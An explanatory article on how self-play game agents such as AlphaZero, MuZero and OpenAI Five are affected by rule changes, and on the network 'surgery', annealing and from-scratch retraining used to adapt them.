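# Retraining self-play game agents when the rules change

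## Self-play training and the kinds of rule change

In self-play, a game-playing program, or agent, learns from games against current or past copies of itself, without human examples of good play. In the late 2010s, DeepMind's AlphaZero used this method to defeat the strongest programs in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). OpenAI Five used it to defeat the world champions of Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map.

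Such agents learn under a particular rule set, meaning the complete rules of a game, including its board, its pieces or characters, and its winning condition. Rule sets change when video game publishers issue patches, which are updates that alter characters, items or the map, and when board game players invent variants by altering a few rules. An agent trained on millions of games under the old rules may then play worse, and sometimes it cannot play at all. The outcome depends on which parts of the agent were shaped by the old rules.

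### How AlphaZero picks a move

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) describes the network as a function of a position s, written (p, v) = f(s). The policy network is the part that computes p, which gives each possible move a probability. The value network is the part that computes v, the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

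One move from AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, shows what the search adds. AlphaZero had White. Stockfish had just moved its queen to f8 on move 29, and White could, among other things, push a pawn to c6 or to d5. AlphaZero's method of looking ahead, Monte Carlo tree search, works through such a choice by running many simulations, and each simulation goes through the same steps:

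1. Start from the position on the board and follow moves down the tree of positions already examined, preferring moves with a high policy probability, a high average value so far and few previous visits.
2. On arriving at a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and run the network on it.
3. Carry the network's value for the new position back up the path, so that it enters the average of every move that led there.

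When the simulations end, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In this position the search explored c6, and AlphaZero eventually played d5.

The balance in the first step has an exact form. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the version in KataGo, an open-source Go program built on AlphaZero's method. The search picks the move with the highest

V + 1.1 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N),

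where V is the move's average value so far, P its policy probability and N the number of visits it has had. Put some invented numbers on the chess example. Suppose c6 has P = 0.5, an average value of 0.60 and 70 visits, while d5 has P = 0.2, an average value of 0.62 and 30 visits. The scores come to about 0.677 and 0.691, so the next simulation goes to d5, although the policy network gave it less than half the probability of c6. What tips the balance is the slightly higher value of the positions after d5. If the value network is wrong about those positions, the extra effort goes to the wrong move.

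Training starts from random weights. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, with 800 simulations per move, and at the end the rules supply the result z: −1, 0 or +1. An optimiser then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy probabilities towards π, the share of visits that each move received in the search, so the network learns to produce in one evaluation something close to what the search found with 800 simulations. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, small. The improved network then plays the next games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a chess run in which this loop went through 44 million games.

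OpenAI Five also learned by self-play, but it does not use tree search. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy network that chooses an action on every fourth frame of the game, directly from its output probabilities. A match takes about 20,000 such choices. The latest version played against itself in 80% of the training games and against older versions in the other 20%.

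### What comes from the rules and what comes from the games

AlphaZero was given the rules of each game. According to the 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues, its search uses them to generate the position after each candidate move, set the probability of every illegal move to zero, determine when a game is over and score the final position. The software that applies the rules is called the simulator. If someone edits the simulator, the search follows the new rules from the next move on, without further training.

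The rest of AlphaZero's skill, judging which moves are promising and who is ahead, comes from playing games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) traces how this knowledge forms by probing the network at successive stages of training. Early on, the network relied mainly on material, the count of pieces on each side. King safety and mobility became important to its value estimate only relatively late. The network learned all this from what tended to win under the rules in force during training, so editing the simulator alone does not change it.

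MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, searches without a simulator of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a network that learns from games to predict what follows from a move. MuZero checks the legality of moves only at the actual position on the board. Deeper in the search tree, it relies on its own predictions. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) shows that in Gomoku, a game of five in a row, the tree contains stones on occupied points and moves after the game has ended. MuZero still plays at a superhuman level, partly because its value estimates stay steady past the end of the game.

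A rule change would affect more of MuZero than of AlphaZero, because MuZero's look-ahead would keep using the old rules until MuZero had trained on new games. OpenAI Five has no look-ahead, so its play under a new patch depends entirely on what its network learned before the patch.

### One algorithm, three networks

DeepMind used the same AlphaZero algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game from random weights. The search, network architecture and settings were the same for all three, except for the amount of exploration noise and the learning rate schedule. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. The chess network then won 155 games and lost 6 out of 1,000 against Stockfish, with the rest drawn. The shogi network won 91.2% of its games against the champion program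 Elmo, and the Go network won 61% against AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor.

These networks were not interchangeable, because their inputs and outputs differed in size. According to the 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues, the chess network takes as input 119 planes, 8×8 grids that record where each kind of piece stands and a few other facts, and outputs probabilities for 4,672 possible moves. The shogi network takes 362 planes of 9×9 and covers 11,259 moves, while the Go network takes 17 planes of 19×19 and covers 362 moves. Specialisation can go further, even within a single game. Yin, Yang and colleagues report in *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) that AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft, consisted of a separately trained agent for each of the game's three races.

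Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) wrote in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's plain-language announcement of the *Science* paper, that AI systems can master specific skills while "often failing when presented with even slightly modified tasks". They counted AlphaZero as a step towards overcoming this problem. That is a fair claim about the learning procedure, which worked for three games, but it leaves open how well any one of the trained networks would play a modified game.

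### Kinds of rule change

After some rule changes, the network's inputs and outputs no longer match the game, and the program cannot run until it is modified. After others, the network still runs, but its evaluations are out of date. The last column of the table below is inferred from how the agents work, so measured results may differ.

| What changes | Example | Do inputs and outputs fit? | Do the learned judgments hold? |
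|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | A Dota 2 hero's attack becomes weaker | Yes | Mostly, with errors in close decisions |
| Content | A new hero or item | No, the network has no place for it | Mostly for the old content; none exist for the new |
| Board size | Go on 13×13 points instead of 19×19 | Depends on the architecture | Better for local fights than for the whole board |
| Starting position | Chess960, which shuffles the back rank | Yes, apart from the encoding of castling | Poorly in the opening, better later |
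| Legal moves | No castling; pawns that step sideways | Often | Not where the move mattered |
| Winning condition | The player who used to win now loses | Yes | From almost entirely to not at all |
| The whole game | Shogi instead of chess | No | Very little |

A single patch can combine several kinds of rule change. Valve's updates to Dota 2 change game mechanics, heroes, items and the map. Yin and colleagues note that new versions of the game degraded the trained model's performance.

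Whether a network can run on a new board depends partly on its architecture. Many networks end in fully connected layers, which hold separate weights for every point on the board, so a network for 19×19 Go has the wrong number of weights for 13×13. A fully convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole board and accepts any size, which is why Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) chose this design in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. Even when the network accepts the new input, the input's meaning may have changed. Berner and colleagues warn that changes to the game or to their own code can alter what a categorical input stands for. If the number that stood for one item now stands for another, the network runs on false information without producing an error message.

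Some new moves already have an output in the existing network. AlphaZero's chess outputs specify a starting square, a direction and a distance, whatever the piece. If a rule change let pawns step sideways, that move would use the same output as a rook or king making the same step, though the network would not have learned when a pawn should make it. The chess network has no output for dropping captured pieces back onto the board, as shogi players do. The shogi network has seven extra output planes for drops and fourteen input planes that count captured pieces.

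The length of a rule change is a poor predictor of how much it harms a trained agent. In Hex, two players race to connect opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones, while in misère Hex, whoever connects loses. A Hex network's inputs and outputs still fit the misère game, but its value estimates are now high for exactly the positions a player should avoid. The search gets the true result only where a simulated game ends, and early on it reaches few such positions. Counting stalemate as a win in chess also changes the winning condition, but Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) report in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* that it affects little besides certain endgames.

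A ban on castling falls between these extremes. Castling moves the king from the centre towards a corner and brings a rook into play in a single move, and chess players usually castle before they attack. If DeepMind's engineers deleted castling from the simulator, AlphaZero's search would no longer include it for either side at any depth. But the value network was trained on games in which a king in the centre early on was often about to castle, so it would still rate those positions as if the king could reach safety that way. The search uses these ratings to choose moves, so the errors would affect play. They partly cancel when both kings are stuck in the centre and matter most when only one is.

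The policy network has a similar fault. Tomašev and colleagues, who trained a new network for each of nine chess variants, found that AlphaZero's network for ordinary chess strongly prefers the Berlin Defence for Black when White opens with the king's pawn. White's main reply is to castle on move four. If the rules forbid castling, White can't play this line, but the old policy network would still lead Black into the Berlin, which it learned to prefer from games in which White castled.

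Three things limit the damage. First, AlphaZero's input includes planes that record whether each side may still castle, and the engineers could set them to "no". The network's training included that setting in positions where a king or rook had already moved, but hardly ever with both sides' pieces still on their starting squares, so its ratings in the opening would be extrapolations. Second, the search helps where an exposed king loses by force within a few moves, because the rules give the true score of any checkmate inside the tree. It would still miss a slow attack that succeeds much later. Third, the value of material, which the network learned first, would need little revision, since Tomašev and colleagues estimate that a knight is worth about three pawns with or without castling.

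### Ways to respond

The people who maintain an agent can respond to a rule change in several ways, which differ in how much of the old network they keep and when they pay for the training:

- Zero-shot play: use the old network under the new rules with no further training.
- Continued training: convert the network to fit the changed game and resume the original run, as OpenAI did after patches to Dota 2.
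- Fine-tuning: take the finished network as the starting point for a separate training run on the new rule set.
- Training from scratch: discard the network and begin again from random weights, which Soemers and colleagues describe as the general practice when AlphaZero-like agents move to a new game.
- Training on many rule sets in advance: vary the rules during the original training so that one network covers them all, as Wu did with board sizes and several rules of Go.

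## How OpenAI Five's network was carried across changes to Dota 2

OpenAI Five is the best-documented case of continued training. OpenAI had usually trained each major revision of its Dota 2 system from scratch, as it explained after a public match in August 2018 (OpenAI, 2018). For OpenAI Five, the company built tools to convert a trained network, a procedure it called surgery. These tools allowed it to continue a single training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019.

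### The agent and its changing game

OpenAI Five has one network of about 159 million parameters. About 84% of them belong to an LSTM, a recurrent layer that takes its previous output as part of its next input, giving the network a memory of the match so far. For each decision, the network receives about 16,000 numbers describing what its team can see, such as positions and health. Five copies play together, one for each hero on the team. The agent can play 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Hand-written scripts make some decisions, including which items to buy and where to send the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

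Berner and colleagues give three reasons why the network's surroundings kept changing:

- The team redesigned the training process, the observations and the network itself as it learned what worked.
- It had started with a simplified game and added items, actions and heroes piece by piece.
- Valve published new versions of Dota 2, and the agent had to play the latest one for a fair comparison with human players.

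Changes came roughly every two weeks. OpenAI later trained an agent from scratch in a run called Rerun, which took about two months. At that pace, a new agent would have been several changes out of date before it played well.

This is the list of major changes that Berner and colleagues published, with the size of the network after each:

| Date | Change | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2018 | Start of the run | 43.44 |
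| 17 August | Dota 2 version 7.19, with new items and abilities | 43.56 |
| 18 August | One courier per team; removal of "cheating" observations | 43.81 |
| 26 August | LSTM doubled in size | 156.74 |
| 27 September | Support for more heroes | 156.81 |
| 3 October | Observation: when the monster Roshan appears | 156.81 |
| 12 October | Item: Bottle | 156.81 |
| 19 October | Observation: shop stock; some obsolete observations removed | 156.29 |
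| 24 October | Observation: timers for neutral creeps and runes | 156.29 |
| 7 November | Observation: delay after swapping items; some obsolete observations removed | 156.22 |
| 28 November | Item: Divine Rapier; better observation of enemy heroes out of sight | 156.22 |
| 10 December | Observation: temporary effects on units other than heroes | 157.38 |
| 14 December | Actions: buyback, using consumable items on allies; two new observations | 157.65 |
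| 20 December | Dota 2 version 7.20, with new items, a new item slot and a changed map | 157.68 |
| 23 January 2019 | Better observation of area effects, effect durations and one item | 158.50 |
| 5 April | Dota 2 version 7.21, with new items and abilities | 158.50 |

Berner and colleagues list 15 surgeries after the start of training, but they also mention "over twenty". In *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) mark 18 on a chart and report 20 in the text. On any of these counts, OpenAI's own engineers made most of the changes, since only three entries in the list are new versions of the game from Valve.

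Those three were large, though. The gaming site Hotspawn reported that patch 7.20 altered 100 of the 116 heroes then in the game and reworked the abilities of 37. Valve also redrew the map, moved the neutral monster camps, added five items and gave teleport scrolls their own slot. Patch 7.21 changed 112 of the 116 heroes, according to Hotspawn.

OpenAI did not adopt new versions immediately. Valve released 7.20 on 19 November 2018 and 7.21 in late January 2019 (DBLTAP, *Dota 2 New Patch*), and OpenAI performed the corresponding surgeries about one month and two months later, respectively. OpenAI Five was still using version 7.20d when it played the professional team Alliance on 1 February. The final upgrade was quicker. In late March, *Valve releases patch 7.21d following conclusion of Stockholm major* (gabhernandez, 2019) described small balance changes. OpenAI moved the agent to 7.21d on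 5 April, eight days before it beat the world champions, OG, on that version.

In one case the team avoided a rule change instead of training the agent to handle it. Patch 7.20 replaced two of the hero Lich's abilities, Sacrifice with Sinister Gaze and Ice Armor with Frost Shield (*Reworked hero abilities*). OpenAI (2019) removed Lich from the agent's pool because of these changes, so the final version plays 17 heroes instead of 18.

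### Making the new network act like the old one

After most changes the old weights are still useful, but the new network also has weights with no old values to copy. Developers normally start new weights at random values. Berner and colleagues explain that in a trained network, noise from these random weights spreads through the rest of the network and makes the agent play badly, and the large corrections that follow destroy behaviour it had already learned.

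OpenAI therefore required the converted network to behave, at first, exactly like the old one. If only the architecture changes, the requirement is

π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o,

where π is the old policy network and π̂ is the new one. The two may have different numbers of weights, so long as they give every action the same probability in every situation. Training then continues from π̂.

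This is a function-preserving transformation. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced the idea for image recognition, so that researchers could try larger networks without spending weeks training each one from random weights. Because the larger network starts with exactly the same outputs as the smaller one, it has no initial period of poor performance, and researchers don't need to freeze its old layers to protect them from the new ones. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a widened network reached the same final accuracy as one trained from random weights, but sooner.

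### Adding a unit to a layer

Suppose one layer of the network computes y = W₁x + B₁ and the next computes z = W₂y + B₂. To add units to the first of these layers, Berner and colleagues set

Ŵ₁ = [W₁ ; R], B̂₁ = [B₁ ; R], Ŵ₂ = [W₂ , 0].

R stands for random numbers. The semicolon marks rows added below the old ones, and the comma marks columns added beside them. The weights into the new units are random, and the weights out of them are zero.

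A tiny invented network shows why this works. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and each hidden unit passes on the weighted sum of its inputs, or 0 if the sum is negative. With inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, it computes:

- h₁ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.0
- h₂ = 1 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5
- z = 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0

Now add a third hidden unit with random incoming weights, say 0.3 and 0.1, and an outgoing weight of 0:

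- h₃ = 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5
- z = 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 1.0

The output is the same as before, and would be for any other inputs, because the network multiplies h₃ by zero.

The new unit can still learn. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and the right output was 1.5, so the error is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5. Training moves each weight against its gradient, which measures how the loss changes with a small change in that weight. The gradient for the unit's outgoing weight is the error times the unit's value, −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to 0.025.

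The gradient for an incoming weight is the error times the outgoing weight times the input. It is zero on the first step because the outgoing weight is zero, but it is nonzero on the second, so all of the unit's weights train from then on. If the old weights stay fixed for simplicity, the output on the second step is 1.0125 and the error is −0.4875, and the incoming weights move from 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.3012 and 0.1024.

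Setting all the new weights to zero would also leave the output unchanged, but the new unit would never contribute anything. Because h₃ = 0, the gradient of the outgoing weight is −0.5 × 0 = 0, and the gradients of the incoming weights are zero as before. No new weight changes on the first step, so every later step starts from the same zeros.

Later work confirmed this for much larger additions. Khemais (2026), in *Exact Network Surgery*, inserted blocks of layers into a language model, each with a gate, a single number that multiplies the block's output. When both the gate and the block's output weights started at zero, every gradient in the block stayed at exactly zero for all 600 steps. When only the gate started at zero, the gate moved on the first step and the weights behind it began to receive gradients on the second, the same order as in the small example. *What Does Model Growth Really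 Add?* (2026) divides current methods for deepening a network without changing its output into those that zero the gate and those that zero the output weights. OpenAI's method for widening layers, from several years earlier, also relies on zero output weights. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) rules out new layers made entirely of zeros because they cannot train.

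Setting new weights to zero carries another risk when a layer gains several units at once. Two units that start with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive the same gradients, so they stay identical and add no more capacity than one unit would. Random incoming weights prevent this. Berner and colleagues call initialising weights to zero "a dangerous business" and recommend zeroing as few as possible.

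Chen and colleagues had instead widened layers by copying an existing unit and dividing its outgoing weight between the two copies. In the example, each copy of h₂ would have an outgoing weight of 0.2, for an output of 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0. Because the copies are identical, someone must add a little noise to separate them unless the training method has its own randomness. The added noise means the wider network matches the old one only approximately.

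### New observations

Most of the surgeries on OpenAI Five added observations. In October 2018, for example, the team added three numbers giving the time until neutral creeps, bounties and runes would appear. The requirement π̂(o) = π(o) makes no sense here, because the new network takes a longer input than the old one.

Berner and colleagues solved this by going one step further back. Before the network receives anything, a program called the encoder, E, turns the state of the game, s, into the list of numbers o. A new observation changes the encoder but not the game, so the requirement becomes

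π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s)) for every game state s.

The new encoder and new network together must produce the same action probabilities as the old pair in every situation. The engineers did this by setting the weights for the new inputs to zero, Ŵ = [W, 0].

These zeros do not prevent learning, because the input each weight multiplies comes from the game and is usually not zero. Suppose the small network gets a third input, x₃ = 10, for the number of seconds until the next rune. Its weights into h₁ and h₂ start at zero, so the output stays at 1.0. With the same error of −0.5, their gradients are −0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = −4 and −0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = −2, so both weights start changing immediately, by different amounts.

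In practice, the difficulty was often keeping track of which weights belonged to which inputs. If the rune timer enters the list between x₁ and x₂ instead of at the end, the weights for x₂ must move one place along. If they don't, the network multiplies the timer by them, which gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = 0 and an output of 2.4 instead of 1.0. In OpenAI Five, thousands of inputs feed many separate layers, and engineers had been working out by hand which weights to keep and which to start afresh.

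Raiman and colleagues automated this choice. Their method has three steps:

1. Record the name and position of every input feature in the old and the new version.
2. For each version, find out which weights each feature interacts with.
3. Compare the two maps. Weights whose features have only changed position move with them, and weights that interact with a new feature start afresh.

The OpenAI team built the second step's map between features and weights in two ways. The first uses gradients when every input except the one at position t is zero. In the first layer, only the weights that multiply input t then have a nonzero gradient, so a program can identify which weights belong to which feature. This fails if another part of the network blocks the gradient. The second method replaces the network's arithmetic with logical operations on sets. Each feature's label passes through the network,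 and each weight collects the labels of the features that reach it.

Raiman and colleagues tested both methods by adding 12 new features for each hero to the version of the agent that played OG. With ordinary random weights, the gradient method found only 49% of the interactions. It found all of them once they made the weights positive and replaced operations that block gradients, such as taking a maximum, with averages. The label method found them all without these changes. With either method, 98.68% of the old parameters could be copied directly into the new network. The label method took about 38 seconds and the gradient method about 15 minutes.

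Once a fully connected layer has mixed the features, the technique can follow only groups of features that the network processes separately, such as allied and enemy units. It also depends on names, so if Valve replaces an ability and the feature keeps its old name, the two maps match and the old weights carry over unchanged. Raiman and colleagues left open how to continue training after surgery "without scrambling transferred weights".

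### A larger memory

OpenAI doubled the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units on 26 August 2018, three days after OpenAI Five lost its second match at The International, the annual Dota 2 world championship. This more than tripled the size of the whole network. Of all the surgeries, this one met the requirement least well.

In an ordinary layer, the weights into a new unit are separate from the weights out of it, so one set can be random and the other zero. In an LSTM, the units feed back into one another. Random new weights would therefore disturb the old units at the next time step, while zeros would leave all the new units identical, and training would never make them differ. Berner and colleagues compromised by using random values much smaller than the existing weights. They tried different scales and chose the largest that did not noticeably reduce the agent's TrueSkill, a rating on which a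 gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins 80% of games.

A converted network may not need to match the old one exactly. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) enlarged trained language models by a cruder method, shrinking all the old weights to 40% of their value, filling the new places with zeros and adding noise everywhere. This changed the output, but the models were back at their old level within a few steps and ended up better than models enlarged by Net2Net. Doubling the parameter count was the most reliable choice, and beyond a certain growth factor, training from scratch worked just as well. By comparison, OpenAI's August surgery multiplied the parameters by about 3.6.

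A self-play agent produces its own training games, so if surgery makes it play badly, it learns from bad games against an equally bad opponent. A language model recovering from a similar change still trains on the same text as before. OpenAI therefore had a stronger reason than language model developers to insist that the network behave nearly the same after surgery.

### Parts that could not be removed

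Game updates can also remove features. Patch 7.20, for example, deleted an item called Ring of Aquila. Deleting the corresponding weights from a network usually changes its output, which surgery was required to preserve, and Berner and colleagues write that most surgeries of this kind were impossible. The network therefore kept some obsolete inputs, which the engineers fixed at constant values. They were able to remove some observations on 19 October and 7 November 2018, reducing the parameter count by about 525,000 and 66,000 respectively.

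An input left over from early in the project turned out to hurt the agent's play. The team had varied a setting called team spirit, which determines how far the five heroes share their rewards, and had given the network 128 learned numbers to represent the current setting. The team soon stopped varying team spirit but left the numbers in. Much later, while debugging a failed surgery, someone replaced them all with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one. Nudging the numbers in other directions always made the agent worse. Berner and colleagues could not explain why zero was special. They suspect that training had missed the improvement because using zeros raised the win rate without raising the more detailed rewards the agent trained on, such as those for collecting gold.

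### Restarting the run

After converting a network, OpenAI set the learning rate to zero for the first several hours of training. The optimiser, Adam, sets the size of each step using running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and the old averages no longer suited the network's new shape. During these hours the agent played games and Adam updated its averages, but no weights changed. The mix of training games had also settled by the time learning resumed.

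The stored past versions that served as opponents also needed surgery, because they had to run on the newest code. Games against them kept the agent from forgetting how to beat strategies it no longer used itself. Every stored版本 was converted in the same way as the current network, but mistakes mattered more. The current network could recover from a slightly faulty conversion through further training, whereas a stored opponent never trained again and would stay weaker.

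A past version damaged by a faulty conversion would also have appeared less often as an opponent. The system gave each past version a quality score, lowered the score whenever the current agent beat that version, and chose low-scoring versions less often. As damaged versions gradually dropped out, training would have lost the variety they were included to provide.

### New actions and new rules

The conversions described so far keep the agent's behaviour the same. When the game itself changes, the same behaviour may no longer win.

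Some new actions can start as copies of old ones. At first, a single output of the network controlled both where a hero walked and where it placed a ward, an item that reveals part of the map. Heroes often dropped wards in the direction they seemed to be walking, and the team guessed that the output was devoted mostly to movement. According to OpenAI, the engineers split it into two copies with the same weights, one for walking and one for wards. The split did not immediately change how the heroes played, but it allowed each copy to learn its own task.

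Buyback, which lets a dead hero pay gold to return to the fight immediately, was harder. A script had controlled it, and OpenAI wanted the network to take over. The engineers first made the switch in all training games at once. As expected, the network used buyback worse than the script had, because it had never practised it. Since every hero on both sides now misused buyback, the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which allies and enemies often buy back at the wrong time, and its overall skill dropped significantly. Berner and colleagues thought it would probably have recovered, but only by repeating a large amount of training.

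OpenAI phased changes in gradually, which it called annealing. The share of training games that used the new action or rule rose slowly from 0% to 100%. Early on, most games still rewarded the old strategy while the agent practised the new action in the rest. If the agent's TrueSkill fell along the way, the team went back and raised the share more slowly. The network controlled buyback from 14 December 2018.

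Even gradual introductions sometimes failed. The agent might quickly learn never to use a new action, because its early attempts went badly, and so never discover the few situations in which the action helps.

Another change affected a strategy that depended on the old rules. Until August 2018, each hero in OpenAI Five's games had its own courier, which enemies could not kill. These couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, so the agent had learned to attack without pausing to recover. In the normal game, a team shares one courier, which enemies can kill. OpenAI switched to the normal rule less than a week before the matches at The International. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says that the developers expected a temporary drop in performance, but did not blame the courier for the two defeats.

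Valve's new versions of Dota 2 caused less trouble than buyback. For version upgrades and some other changes to the environment, Berner and colleagues found it "relatively stable" to simply install the new version on the machines that ran the training games. The old policy played well enough under the new rules to adapt smoothly, but the team still phased changes in where it could.

A patch affecting 100 heroes was easier to absorb than a single action. One likely reason is that the network had already trained on a varied game. OpenAI randomised the heroes' starting gold, armour, movement speed and other attributes in training, as well as the items they bought, so a patch that makes a hero slightly slower may leave its speed within the range the network had already seen. Scripts, rather than the network, chose which items to buy, so the agent did not have to learn part of each patch. The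 team had also removed Lich, whose new abilities would have been harder to adapt to.

It is difficult to tell from the published ratings how much skill the agent lost with each patch. When two agents trained on different versions of the game play each other, the one that trained on the version being played has an advantage. OpenAI reported that the final agent won 99.9% of games against the agent that had played at The International, but noted that these games took place on the current patch, which the older agent had never trained on. The TrueSkill history has the same bias, since OpenAI rated every past agent on version 7.21d. The curve bends at around 600 PFlops/s-days of training (one PFlops/s-day is the computation done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second). Buyback and version 7.20 both arrived at about that point, and Berner and colleagues believe the bend partly reflects the unfamiliar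 rules under which they rated the earlier agents.

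## What continued training saved and what it lost

The published ratings favour later versions of OpenAI Five, so they can't show whether ten months of surgery had harmed the agent. To test this more directly, OpenAI trained an agent called Rerun from random weights after OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019. Rerun trained without surgery, using the final version of the game, the final network architecture and the full set of heroes and items from the start.

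Berner and colleagues report that after about two months, Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. That corresponds to a TrueSkill gap of about 20 points.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 July 2019 |
| Optimisation, in PFlops/s-days | 770 ± 50 at the championship match, 820 ± 50 at the end | 150 ± 5 |
| Processors (GPUs) for optimisation | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
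| Processors (CPUs) for running games | 80,000 to 172,800 | 51,200 |
| Time steps per batch | 1.0 to 3.1 million | 1.0 million |
| Final learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |

The paper's main text once gives Rerun's end date as 12 June, but its appendix gives 12 July. The July date better fits the two months of training, and it also fits a training schedule that lists a change on day 42. OpenAI stopped the run once it had confirmed that the final code could reproduce OpenAI Five's skill, although Rerun was still improving.

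OpenAI Five trained for only 180 days over ten months, because the team often had to restart the run or return to an earlier copy of the network. The developers described some of these setbacks in an April 2019 Reddit thread that team member nadipity opened. Some surgeries failed without an error message, and the agent began to behave strangely after the restart. In the weeks before the match against OG, training runs were slowly going wrong, so the team undid many recent changes and resumed from an older copy.

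OpenAI said the agent had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in training, up from 10,000 years when it lost at The International. The company attributed the later victories to eight times more training compute. The run already used nearly all of the project's computers, so the only way to add compute was to train for longer. Starting again would have discarded the training already done.

### Ten months or forty

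In what they call a "naive comparison," Berner and colleagues estimate that training a new agent for two months in place of each of twenty major surgeries would have made the project last 40 months instead of ten. They do not give a figure for compute, but twenty agents at 150 PFlops/s-days each would have used 3,000 PFlops/s-days, about 3.9 times what OpenAI Five had used by its championship match.

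Whether continued training saved time and compute depends heavily on how many restarts it replaced. Ten months and 770 PFlops/s-days are enough for about five runs as long as Rerun, so continued training saved time and compute only if the alternative was more than five full runs. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they would probably have made fewer changes without surgery. Restarting only for Valve's three new versions of the game would have taken six months and 450 PFlops/s-days.

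Not every run from scratch would have had to last two months. Rerun reached a TrueSkill of 210 in 13 days and needed another 29 to reach 258. Twenty runs of 13 days would have taken 260 days, less than the ten months the project took, and the agents would have been good enough for some tests. They would have been less useful for testing features that matter only at high skill, such as the items Bottle and Divine Rapier. With surgery, Berner and colleagues always had a strong agent to try such features on, and they write that training from scratch would have made it impossible to test and refine them.

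Other assumptions make the estimate too low. Rerun took only two months partly because the team had already learned from OpenAI Five which settings worked. They didn't yet know this in autumn 2018, so training an agent from scratch then might have taken much longer. Berner and colleagues see "little need for surgery" when the game and the code are finished and well understood from the start, which was not the case for their project.

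The compute figures also cover only optimisation (adjusting the network's weights), which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Running the network during training games took another 30%, simulating the games 30%, and everything else 10%. If these shares were the same in every run, the ratio of 3.9 also holds for total cost, but the total was more than three times the cost of optimisation. OpenAI did not publish the total. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* that replicating AlphaStar, a comparable project, would cost several million dollars.

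### What a single patch costs

OpenAI did not report how much training each new version of Dota 2 required. The best measurements come from *Slay the Spire 2*, a single-player card game. Wang, Guo and colleagues trained an agent called SpireZero on it and followed the agent through two of the publisher's updates (*What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, 2026). SpireZero learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), as OpenAI Five did. In PPO, the agent plays a batch of games with its current policy. The algorithm then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change before the next batch.

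Version 0.113 changed 57 cards, 69 relics and 35 monsters. Without retraining, SpireZero's win rate fell by up to 10 percentage points, depending on the character it played. Wang and colleagues reversed the changes one at a time and found that, for one character, the Ironclad, a weakened card called Forgotten Ritual accounted for almost all of the loss. Continued training restored the earlier win rate within three to five hours, using about 3% of the experience that training from scratch had required. The retrained agent still played the old version as well as an agent trained only on that version.

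Version 0.114 changed 40 cards, nearly all of which belonged to another character, the Fool. The agent's win rate with the Fool fell from 55% to 21%. After 300 million more decisions, the agent had regained only 10 of the 34 lost percentage points, no faster than it had learned the character in the first place. Continued training therefore saved hardly any time after this update, although it had saved nearly all of it after the other one.

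SpireZero has no opponent, so these figures may not carry over to self-play. In Dota 2, both sides must adapt to a patch, and an agent may need new strategies to counter those its opponent has found. But if the patch hurts both sides' play equally, an agent can still win half its games while it learns.

### The order of changes

Rerun handled Divine Rapier worse than OpenAI Five did. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, and any ally or enemy can then pick it up. OpenAI Five's training had included it since November 2018 without apparent trouble. When Rerun began to use the item, its rewards and TrueSkill fell. OpenAI repeated the experiment with the item banned, and the agent kept improving.

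Berner and colleagues suspect that the deciding factor was each agent's team spirit, the reward-sharing setting, when it first encountered the item Divine Rapier. At 0, each hero receives only its own reward, and at 1, every hero receives the team's average. OpenAI Five's team spirit was already 1 when Divine Rapier was added, while Rerun's started at 0.3 and later rose to 0.8.

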